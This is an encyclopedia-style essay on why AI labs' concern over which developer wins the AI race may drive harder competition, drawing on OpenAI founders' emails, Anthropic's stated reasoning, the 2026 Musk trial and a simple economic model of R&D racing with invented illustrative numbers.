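# Caring who wins the AI race as a motive for competing harder

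## What it means for an AI lab to care who wins

Caring who wins the AI race means preferring that one developer of artificial intelligence (AI) rather than another leads the field or finishes first, apart from the profit that winning brings. The idea dates back at least to the emails in which OpenAI's founders planned their organisation. A company with this preference usually reasons that advanced AI is coming whatever it does, that the technology is dangerous, and that people who take the danger seriously should build it before people who do not. This reasoning may give the company a reason to hurry, even though it sounds like a case for caution.

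### The labs and what they race for

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Pejic (2026) writes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that three labs dominated the market until recently: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. He puts Meta and SpaceX, which makes Grok, well behind. Pejic thinks Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 left a race between Anthropic and Google, because OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter against Anthropic's $17 billion, ran far larger losses and will struggle to raise money on similar terms. Parekh (2026), writing eight days earlier in *AI*, instead saw a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models he rated equal in quality. Chinese developers such as Z.ai follow with open-weight models, which anyone may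 download and run.

None of the leading AI labs has defined what winning the race would mean, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several candidates: artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own, better successors), talent, the best models, or just the best test scores. The race may also have no endpoint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, distinguished a race to some technological endpoint from a perpetual race to stay ahead, and called the case for an endpoint speculative. That case is less speculative now, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace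 the Frontier*, the September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, reports that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. A lab that got it working well before the others might gain a permanent lead.

Coming first could make a lab money. Askell and colleagues note that a first mover can patent its innovations or keep them secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and buy up scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do. They also note that late entrants can copy the leader's research, know more about the market and face clearer rules, and that some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh the first mover's.

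A leader may also have more influence over how others behave. Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for leading by example so that rivals adopt its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this works better from first place.

The largest prize would be lasting power. Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, refers to "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings". But a prospectus is written to sell shares, and the recent record gives little support to the idea that a lead lasts. Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model*, from July 2026, describes labs overtaking one another with each release while open-weight models close the gap. The belief in a permanent winner therefore rests on a forecast that AI self-improvement will widen the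 gaps that competition has so far kept narrow. Much of what follows depends on that forecast, since a rival's victory is far less alarming if it lasts six months.

### Three motives

Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Cedar, are each working toward an AI system that can run drug research on its own. Either would deliver the same system to the same hospitals at the same price. Alder's managers may want to finish first for three different reasons, which are easiest to tell apart by asking how they would react if Cedar won.

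If Alder wants profit, the news is bad because Cedar will make the sales. If Alder cares about common benefit, meaning what users and society gain from the technology whichever lab delivers it, the news is good because patients will get the drugs. If Alder cares who wins, the news is bad even apart from the lost sales. The following invented numbers illustrate the difference by showing how much Alder values each outcome, in arbitrary units.

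| Alder's motive | Alder wins | Cedar wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Common benefit | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Concern over who wins | 0 | −50 | 50 |

The last column measures Alder's reason to be first rather than second. Common benefit is the largest figure in the table, but it adds nothing to that column. It gives Alder a reason to want the drugs soon, but Cedar's researchers could deliver them just as well as Alder's. The 50 is the rival-win harm, which is the loss Alder expects if Cedar wins, apart from Alder's own lost profit. Its size depends on Alder's beliefs about Cedar, which may be wrong.

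Real labs mix the three motives, and their public statements don't show how strong each one is. The profit motive is easy to see. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was advertising a $30 trillion potential market to investors while its chief executive called for a slower pace.

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially describe their aim as benefiting humanity. Anthropic's prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the successive wordings of OpenAI's mission, which since 2024 has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits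 all of humanity". This wording doesn't specify who must build it, so on a literal reading a rival could fulfil OpenAI's mission.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are legally required to consider interests beyond their shareholders'. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explains that the board decides how to weigh those interests. The duty does not distinguish between wanting humanity to benefit and wanting humanity to benefit from this company in particular.

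Most of the evidence for the third motive comes from people who watch the labs. The Week's *Anthropic*, a press round-up, quotes Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, who says Amodei believes that survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors. It also quotes Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post. A former employee told her that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the firm to gain more power because they believe they are building AI for all humanity. In this account, the aim of benefiting everyone becomes a reason to care who wins. Amodei rejects part of this picture in his November essay, where he denies that the race to the top is a rush to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one.

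### Conduct and control

Alder could fear Cedar's victory for two different reasons. One is a conduct-based concern that Cedar takes fewer precautions, because it tests its models too little, guards them badly, or releases them when something looks wrong. The other is a control-based concern that Cedar's owners, or the government behind them, would hold enormous power or impose their values on everyone else. Alder might object to that outcome even if Cedar were careful and its system did exactly what Cedar wanted.

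OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the clearest statement of the first kind. OpenAI worried about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A lab that only wanted profit, or that thought it must win no matter what, would have no reason to promise this. But the promise depends on the rival's goals ("value-aligned") as well as its conduct ("safety-conscious"), and a lab with control-based worries could use the condition about goals to disqualify almost anyone. According to Euronews (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the commitment to step aside.

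Amodei's essays express concern about both how AI developers behave and who they are. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully the people who build AI train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a concern that would remain even if such a state had excellent engineers.

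At OpenAI, the control-based concern is about anyone holding too much power. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that he wants no one to have, as quoted by Euronews. Read strictly, this is a preference against any sole winner, including OpenAI, but a lab with that preference can still race hard to stop anyone else from becoming one. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he emphasises broad access for users and does not mention competing providers, which lets OpenAI stay at the centre while it speaks of spreading power. By November 2026 the company was giving competition a larger place, and its *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

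The distinction matters because safer conduct by a rival may ease only one of the two concerns. Suppose that Cedar adopts every test that Alder runs, lets outside inspectors in, and delays a model when they object. Alder's conduct-based concern should shrink with each step and eventually disappear, along with the extra reason it gave Alder to beat Cedar. Its control-based concern may not shrink at all. It could even grow, because a system that reliably obeys Cedar is more useful to people who Alder thinks shouldn't control it.

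Amodei's September plan has different remedies for concerns about how labs behave and concerns about who holds the technology. He proposes "pacing", which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Between American companies, he relies on common safety standards and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access who check what a lab actually does. These measures all address conduct. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he would keep the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. Safety coordination would not lead him to lift those controls, because they address the concern about who holds the technology.

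In practice, people blur the distinction between objecting to how a competitor behaves and objecting to what it is. Sun calls both OpenAI and the Chinese government "less responsible" competitors, although OpenAI's habits might improve, while the objection to the Chinese government is its political system.

### Effort and precautions

A lab in a race makes two kinds of decision. The first is about effort, meaning how much it spends to move faster, on chips, data centres, researchers, and more and larger training runs. Formal models often represent effort as a yearly chance of reaching the breakthrough, so a lab that spends more can expect to get there sooner. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

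The second concerns precautions, meaning the testing, security and alignment work that lowers the chance of disaster. Alignment work tries to make a system pursue what its developers intend. Askell and colleagues count among these precautions safety tests during development, studies of a system's social effects before release, and a readiness to delay a release or abandon a project that fails the tests. Such work costs money, and it slows a lab down whenever the same people and machines could have been building a less constrained system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that building AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than building it safely.

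*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this as a game. Two developers race over many rounds for a prize, and each plays either safe, which is slower and more expensive, or unsafe, which risks a disaster. Two safe players finish together and split the prize. When a safe player meets an unsafe one, the unsafe player takes the whole prize, and the safe player keeps only the small earnings it made along the way. The game assumes this penalty for caution, so it cannot prove that precautions slow a real lab down, but it does show what a careful lab stands to lose if they do.

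Anthropic had finished training its first Claude model by the summer of 2022, but Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it because he wanted to avoid setting off a race, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Time estimates that the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected it was the right choice but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

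It is harder to establish how much labs give up for precautions today. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says it competes with computing power and talent for limited funds, but gives no total. The company did disclose that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026. That modest share doesn't include the kind of delay that mattered in 2022, when a finished product was held back while a competitor's went on sale.

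Precautions do not always slow a lab down. Customers avoid products they know are unsafe, and accidents bring lawsuits and regulation, so Askell and colleagues expect even a purely profit-seeking company to take some care. Some alignment research also makes models more useful. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the example of training models on human feedback, which the company regards as safety research and which also generates economic value. Further precautions conflict with speed once they stop bringing these benefits.

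### The question

Askell and colleagues analysed labs as if profit were their only motive. They did not believe this, but chose it as a worst case because they thought other motives, such as the wish to benefit people, "will rarely push against" responsible development. That is plausible for benevolence, but concern over who wins may be an exception. This concern is often sincerely moral, and it makes coming second seem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how such a motive could lead government officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

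Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but maintains that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this leads others to do both. He considers this a bad bargain if the "top" is still not safe enough.

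It is disputed whether concern over who wins makes a lab compete harder than profit or common benefit would, and whether the world is safer if it does. A lab that races harder may keep a reckless rival from winning, but it may also bring the dangerous moment forward and push everyone, itself included, to take fewer precautions.

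## How the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic made the argument

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic left a fairly full record of why they thought the world needed another AI lab. OpenAI's record is more candid because it consists largely of private emails between four of the co-founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's published replies. Each side had reasons to release some messages and not others, so the record has gaps. But the co-founders were trying to persuade one another rather than customers or regulators, so the emails are better evidence of motive than a mission statement.

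### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up pay if they succeeded. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

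Altman's message didn't explain why AI was unstoppable or what was wrong with Google. A month later he described some of the plan. The new lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". When it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide. Musk agreed to everything. Altman also advised delaying a planned public letter on regulation until the lab was under way, so the founders put building a competitor first. Musk later testified that he had tried at least one other approach, explaining his fears to President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

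Musk later gave a reason for distrusting Google. In court in 2026, he said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to his testimony, quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to evidence submitted before the trial, Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely and responsibly than the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook. Musk also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time.

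The story about Page comes from Musk's testimony in his own lawsuit, more than ten years after OpenAI's founding. If it is accurate, Musk had both a conduct-based concern, that Page seemed careless about safety, and a control-based one, that Page's values might have determined what a powerful AI was for.

In his emails of 2016, Musk wrote mostly about the control-based concern. In one that OpenAI (2024) published, he estimated that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, would probably have a better than 10% chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years. He thought it wise to overestimate competitors and wanted OpenAI to work with "a high sense of urgency". Two days later Brockman asked him how much to offer new recruits, some of whom Google was also trying to hire. Musk told him to offer more, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme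 mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no sales to lose. Musk raised its pay offers because of what he thought DeepMind would do if it won. This is about as direct an example as the record contains of someone competing harder because they feared the harm a rival's win would cause. But a single email about salaries isn't enough to establish how large the effect was, and any employer bidding against Google would have had to pay well.

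The belief that the wrong people were ahead also helped with recruiting. In November 2015 Brockman hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and to make the conversation about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Within weeks the founders were using that ideal to compete with DeepMind for staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman expected DeepMind to make his new staff large counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. About an hour later he reported that the team felt great, and that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

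An outside correspondent soon challenged the plan, warning Musk in January 2016 that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever conceded to his colleagues that openness would help an unscrupulous developer if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore share less as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the finished AI. Musk answered "Yup". Sharing had been one way the founders meant to keep any single developer from holding too much power. If they later stopped sharing, they would have to rely more on their own lead and good intentions.

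### Billions to match Google

By 2017 the founders had concluded that good intentions and well-paid researchers would not be enough. That July, Sutskever wrote that past AI breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so whoever had faster hardware could achieve more. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000.

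He then listed what OpenAI needed in order "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It had to have the best AI results each year, expand to 5,000 processors as soon as possible, grow from 55 staff to 200 by 2020, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI, and that with the money OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which it was created. None of the four items is about testing or alignment, but the memo was about resources, so their absence is weak evidence of how much Sutskever valued safety work. The list does show that he went directly from wanting a safe outcome to wanting the strongest lab.

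The same month, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and suggested turning OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018 and later into a government project. As with the first rival they feared would win, their response to China was to plan a bigger OpenAI.

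The negotiations over that company broke down over who would control it. In a timeline published while defending itself against Musk, OpenAI wrote that he demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk's email of 13 September 2017 was more moderate. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", that this would change quickly, and that he would end with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Brockman and Sutskever did not trust this, and a week later they told him that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, but said the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator himself if he chose to. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their own decisions. Musk replied that he had had enough and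 would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, advised Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale to compete with Google. DeepMind alone had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. Karpathy warned that a lab that couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla and its revenue. Musk agreed that this was the only way OpenAI could become a counterweight to Google, and he left the board in February when the others would not agree to it. That December he told his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at 0% without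 dramatic change.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, the year after it promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival. The founders had started OpenAI as a nonprofit because they distrusted a rich company that was building AI for profit, but they added the for-profit arm because of the cost of keeping up with that company.

### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his early contribution to the company at $38 million. At the trial, which began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026), and traced OpenAI's founding to Page's insult. He argued that the only way to prevent this outcome was to keep AI away from anyone who wanted to make money from it. He later acknowledged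 that xAI, the AI company he had founded after leaving OpenAI, was for-profit. Axios notes that he avoided having to explain this because SpaceX, which had recently acquired xAI, was in the quiet period before its public offering.

The jury of nine deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, stresses that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose by becoming a for-profit corporation.

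Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still open. According to a Chinese-language legal commentary on Mondaq, which follows the case into August 2026, the judge appointed a mediator in July and Musk had not yet filed an appeal. In June she had expressed doubts about the remaining claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. In 2015, Musk saw Google as controlling the whole field. If the founders wanted to end Google's dominance, they largely succeeded, and the competition the judge described replaced it.

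### Anthropic's version

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic the next year. He explained the decision about four years later in a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In 2019 and 2020, his group had become convinced of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems get better at all kinds of mental tasks when developers train them with more computation and data. OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this. But Amodei's group also concluded that such a consequential technology had to be predictable, controllable and safe in its users' hands, and they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously".

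Amodei declined to go into detail about what the leaders had done wrong. He is also describing a competitor, so his account is better evidence of what Anthropic's founders say they believed than of how OpenAI behaved. He called the years since "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI, but the two companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so each changes the other's behaviour.

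In its 2023 essay on its core views, Anthropic gives another reason for building powerful models. It argues that some serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore need such models to study, and an organisation that can afford to build them. A lab with only this motive would need to be near the frontier but could stay slightly behind its rivals, as Anthropic roughly did for a time. It used its first Claude model for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

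The clearest statement of the competitive reason is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI will arrive whatever the company does, it would rather see careful labs among the leaders than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". *Claude's Constitution* also describes commercial success as central to the company's mission, because it pays for frontier research and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. That makes the profit motive hard to separate from the concern over who wins, since the company can justify almost any gain in revenue as a gain for safety.

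Anthropic's wording is milder than that of Musk's emails. It writes of "labs" in the plural, so another careful company could hold the ground equally well, and it objects that others pay too little attention to safety. But under this reasoning, ground taken by a rival is still lost, so a company that accepts it has a reason to hold its position that a company interested only in common benefit does not have.

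### The argument as five premises

Both sets of founders relied on roughly the same argument, which has five premises:

1. Advanced AI is coming whether or not this lab builds it.
2. Labs differ in how much care they take.
3. The conduct of the leading lab affects how well things turn out.
4. A careful lab can take the lead and stay careful.
5. Its entry does not make its rivals worse.

If all five premises are true, people who take the danger seriously should build advanced AI themselves. Someone worried about who controls AI would change the second premise to "labs differ in what they would do with power", as Musk and his co-founders did when they wrote about dictatorship.

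Altman's first email moves directly from the inevitability of AI to the conclusion. Anthropic's constitution adds the premise that some developers would be more careful than others, and assumes that the leader's conduct matters. At the start, neither group wrote much about whether competition would change a careful lab or how that lab's arrival would affect everyone else. Two exceptions are Karpathy's warning that OpenAI might be doing free research for Google and Anthropic's 2023 essay, which concedes that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and calls the trade-off a balancing act.

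The claims on the list are also in some tension. A founder who accepts them all believes that the new lab will barely affect whether AI arrives but will greatly affect how it does. Both could be true, for example if the lab invents a safety method that others copy. However, the money and talent that would let a lab steer the field would also let it speed the field up.

### Would AI have come anyway?

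"AI is coming anyway" can mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that somebody will build it at about the same time whatever this lab does. The argument depends on the second, stronger claim. If a lab's entry brings AI forward by five years, researchers have five fewer years to work on safety and governments have five fewer years to prepare. The lab then has to weigh that loss against the good its careful conduct might do.

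There is good evidence that somebody would eventually build advanced AI. Karpathy wrote in 2018 that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, that computing power drove most progress, and that others could reproduce any published advance almost immediately. Amodei estimated at the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a smaller company could afford what only Google could have afforded a few years earlier. He regarded the Chinese company DeepSeek as the first company outside the United States to match the engineering of the leading American labs.

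The evidence about timing is much weaker, and some of it comes from the founders themselves. Amodei describes his group as among the first to recognise the scaling hypothesis, when many people inside and outside OpenAI doubted it. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic credits members of its founding team with working out the scaling laws in 2019 and leading the effort to train GPT-3, which it calls arguably the first modern large language model. People who saw early how to build the technology and then built it can't easily claim that it would have arrived on the same schedule without them. Google might have followed the same path one year later or five, and nobody can now find out which.

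Amodei doesn't treat the arrival of AI as certain either. He was 70 to 80 percent confident in rapid progress, and said that a cut in the supply of chips or a stock-market shock, among other things, could halt it. He supports export controls because he thinks they could keep China from getting the best models, which implies that a government can slow a developer down. He also thinks laws could restrain companies in the United States and allied democracies. But he found it hard to imagine the United States and China both slowing down significantly, so his belief that AI is inevitable is mainly a judgement about politics between the two countries. Since then he has called for deliberate pacing, which would be pointless if nobody could influence the timing.

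The usual defence of joining the race anyway is that if Alder stays out, Cedar or another lab will build the same system, so Alder's absence protects nobody and only removes a careful competitor. The strength of this defence depends on how many labs are already racing. Suppose that every lab works independently at the same steady rate of 0.1 breakthroughs a year, so that one lab alone would need ten years on average. These figures are invented, but they show how the effect of Alder's entry changes with the number of labs.

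| Labs already racing | Average wait without Alder | Average wait with Alder | Chance that Alder is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 5 years | 50% |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 2 years | 20% |
| 10 | 1 year | 0.9 years | 9% |

The defence that one more lab changes little works in a crowded field, where Alder brings the breakthrough forward by only about a month. But Alder then has little chance of being first, so its carefulness matters less too. In an almost empty field, Alder has an even chance of keeping a careless rival from winning, but it also halves the time left to prepare. OpenAI entered a field that Musk thought Google dominated completely, so it belongs near the top of the table. Anthropic entered a somewhat fuller one. The defence fits a company founded today far better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic.

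The founders could reply that a new lab may take its researchers from an existing one, a possibility the table leaves out. If Alder hired half of Cedar's people and each lab then worked at half the speed, Alder would still have an even chance of winning, but the average wait would remain ten years. Some of this happened in 2015, when Musk recruited Sutskever from Google. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after that. But OpenAI also brought in new money, bid up researchers' pay and set out to multiply its computing power. DeepMind's reported counteroffers suggest that it fought for its position and did not simply shrink. On balance, OpenAI's entry probably sped the field up, though we can't tell from the emails by how much.

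Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model is the best real test of the defence that someone else would do it anyway. While Anthropic waited, OpenAI released ChatGPT, so someone else did. But Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI in 2015 on the same belief, that someone else would build AI anyway. From Anthropic's position, restraint could not change the race, but people who had reasoned the same way had helped create it.

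The objection that each entrant helps to make the race inevitable rests mainly on the combined effect of the labs' decisions. In the invented example of ten equal labs, any one of them can truthfully claim that leaving would add only about a month to the wait, but if nine left, the wait would grow from one year to ten. Entering is also hard to undo. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its researchers, methods and customers would mostly move to its competitors, so leaving now would slow the field less than staying out in 2021 would have.

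People inside the labs would answer that nobody can make nine competitors leave, and that a founder has to act on what the others will actually do. Anthropic made this argument in a 2023 essay, allowing that slower progress might be preferable but insisting on preparing for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". That is reasonable for a small company without influence over governments. It becomes less convincing as the company grows, because a leading lab can influence those outcomes by lobbying for rules, supporting inspections and offering to slow down if others do.

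### A chain of foundings

People who distrusted the existing AI labs started OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they feared Google. Five years later, Amodei's group left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leaders, and went on to found Anthropic. In October 2022, Musk complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch". Five months later, according to OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI.

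The evidence for this motive is strongest for OpenAI, where fear of Google appears in messages from before the lab existed and from the year after its launch. A desire for profit explains that founding poorly, since Musk offered to cover whatever others did not provide of a $1 billion commitment to a nonprofit. For Anthropic, the evidence is the founders' later explanation, which is consistent but comes from people who now run a very valuable company. The evidence is weakest for xAI. Musk's testimony explains why he objects to OpenAI making money from AI, but not why he responded by starting another company that does the same, and his 2022 complaint was about a valuation, not safety.

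Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. Like Anthropic, the lab was started by a senior researcher from OpenAI, and it has safety in its name. He may have left for reasons similar to those of Anthropic's founders, but people also leave companies over personal quarrels or to run their own research. His 2017 letter shows that he once feared an AI dictatorship under Musk or Hassabis, but not what he thought of OpenAI seven years later. Without better evidence of his reasons, the lab doesn't belong in the chain.

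At least two of the five American companies at or near the AI frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic, exist because their founders did not want somebody else to build advanced AI first. Some of these founders would probably have built AI anyway. They were ambitious and well connected, and anyone who badly wants to work on such an important technology has an incentive to find fault with those already working on it. But their distrust of other developers brought them donors and recruits that a purely commercial start-up would have found harder to attract in 2015.

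Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can reuse this argument. By Anthropic's wording, another careful lab should be unnecessary once there are safety-focused labs at the frontier. But each group of founders judged for itself whether the existing labs were careful enough, and Amodei's group decided that OpenAI was not, even though Musk and Altman had set it up to be the careful one.

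## Why this concern raises effort more than valuing consumers does

Musk raised OpenAI's pay offers because he feared that a DeepMind victory would be harmful. Economists have long studied races and auctions in which a rival's win harms the losers. A simple model from that work explains why this fear makes a lab spend more, and why wanting patients or customers to benefit has a weaker effect.

### A race for one breakthrough

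In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) modelled companies racing to make an invention. Each company pays a running cost for research until one of them succeeds, and spending more raises its chance of succeeding soon. They found that a company spends more when it faces more competition. Glenn Loury had found the opposite a year earlier, assuming that companies pay for all their research at the start. Lee and Wilde's assumption probably fits AI labs better, because labs pay for researchers and computing power year after year, although they also sign large contracts in advance.

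In Lee and Wilde's model the loser gets nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, gives the loser a payoff too, such as the profit from imitating the winner. The version used here also allows that payoff to be negative, since a lab may regard a rival's victory as a harm. Alder and Cedar can then race under these assumptions:

- Alder's effort is x, the yearly rate at which it is likely to reach the breakthrough. At x = 0.2 it would need five years on average if it worked alone. Cedar's effort is y.
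- Alder's running cost is kx²/2 a year, so doubling its effort quadruples the cost. The number k sets how expensive speed is.
- Alder values the outcome at W if it wins and at L if Cedar wins.
- The discount rate is r. At r = 0.05, Alder values a benefit that arrives in a year about 5% less than the same benefit today.

Let V be what the race is worth to Alder while it is still going on. At any moment Alder may win, and exchange V for W, or Cedar may win and leave Alder with L. Meanwhile Alder pays its running cost. These expected gains and losses must add up to the normal yearly return on something worth V, which is rV:

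rV = x(W − V) + y(L − V) − kx²/2

Solving for V gives

V = (xW + yL − kx²/2) / (r + x + y)

Alder now has to choose its effort. A little more effort raises the chance of exchanging V for W, so it brings in W − V. It also raises the running cost, by kx. Alder does best to add effort until the gain and the cost are equal:

W − V = kx

Alder's effort therefore depends on how much better winning is than still racing. A motive makes Alder work harder only if it widens that gap.

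### Common benefit against rival-win harm

Suppose that Alder comes to value the common benefit at B. It gets B whoever wins, so B goes into both W and L. Winning becomes better by B, but the race itself also becomes more valuable, because one of the labs will deliver B eventually. The gap between W and V grows only by the part of B that Alder loses through waiting:

B × r / (r + x + y)

Suppose instead that Alder comes to fear Cedar's victory, and sees it as a harm of D. This lowers L and leaves W alone. The race is now worth less to Alder because it may end badly, and the gap grows by

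D × y / (r + x + y)

For equal stakes, the increase from D is y/r times the increase from B. At a discount rate of 0.05 and efforts of 0.2 each, B adds 0.11 per unit and D adds 0.44, four times as much. These figures and the other results for this model are this reference's own calculations from invented inputs.

If Alder raises its effort from 0.20 to 0.21 while Cedar stays at 0.20, the average wait for the breakthrough falls from 2.5 years to about 2.44, so patients who would have got the drugs anyway get them roughly three weeks sooner. Alder's chance of winning also rises from 50% to about 51.2%, which makes the harm slightly less likely to happen at all. Cutting the chance of the harm by 1.2 percentage points is worth more than getting a benefit of the same size three weeks sooner, so this concern raises effort more than valuing consumers does.

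A lab can value common benefit much more than it fears a rival. With the values from the earlier table of Alder's motives and the same efforts, the common benefit of 100 would add 11 to the gap, the harm of 50 would add 22, and the profit of 10 would add about 6. Alder's concern for patients would therefore motivate it more than profit would, but its fear of Cedar would motivate it twice as much as its concern for patients.

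A discount rate of 5% may understate the harm of delay in medical AI, since patients die while they wait. If the benefit lost value at a rate of 0.2 a year, and everything else kept the rate of 0.05, a unit of B would add more to the case for effort, a little over half of what a unit of D adds. At these speeds, no rate of loss raises that share above two thirds, because a benefit that decays very fast is mostly gone before either lab can deliver it. If a lab cares as much about people in the far future as about people today, its discount rate is near zero, and B gives it almost no reason to hurry.

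The comparison depends much more on Cedar's speed. If Cedar's effort is only 0.05, an average of twenty years to a breakthrough, a unit of D adds no more than a unit of B. If Cedar has no chance of winning, D adds nothing. So a lab that fears its rival works harder when it believes the rival is close, even if that belief is wrong. In this model, following Musk's advice to overestimate competitors would raise effort for that reason alone.

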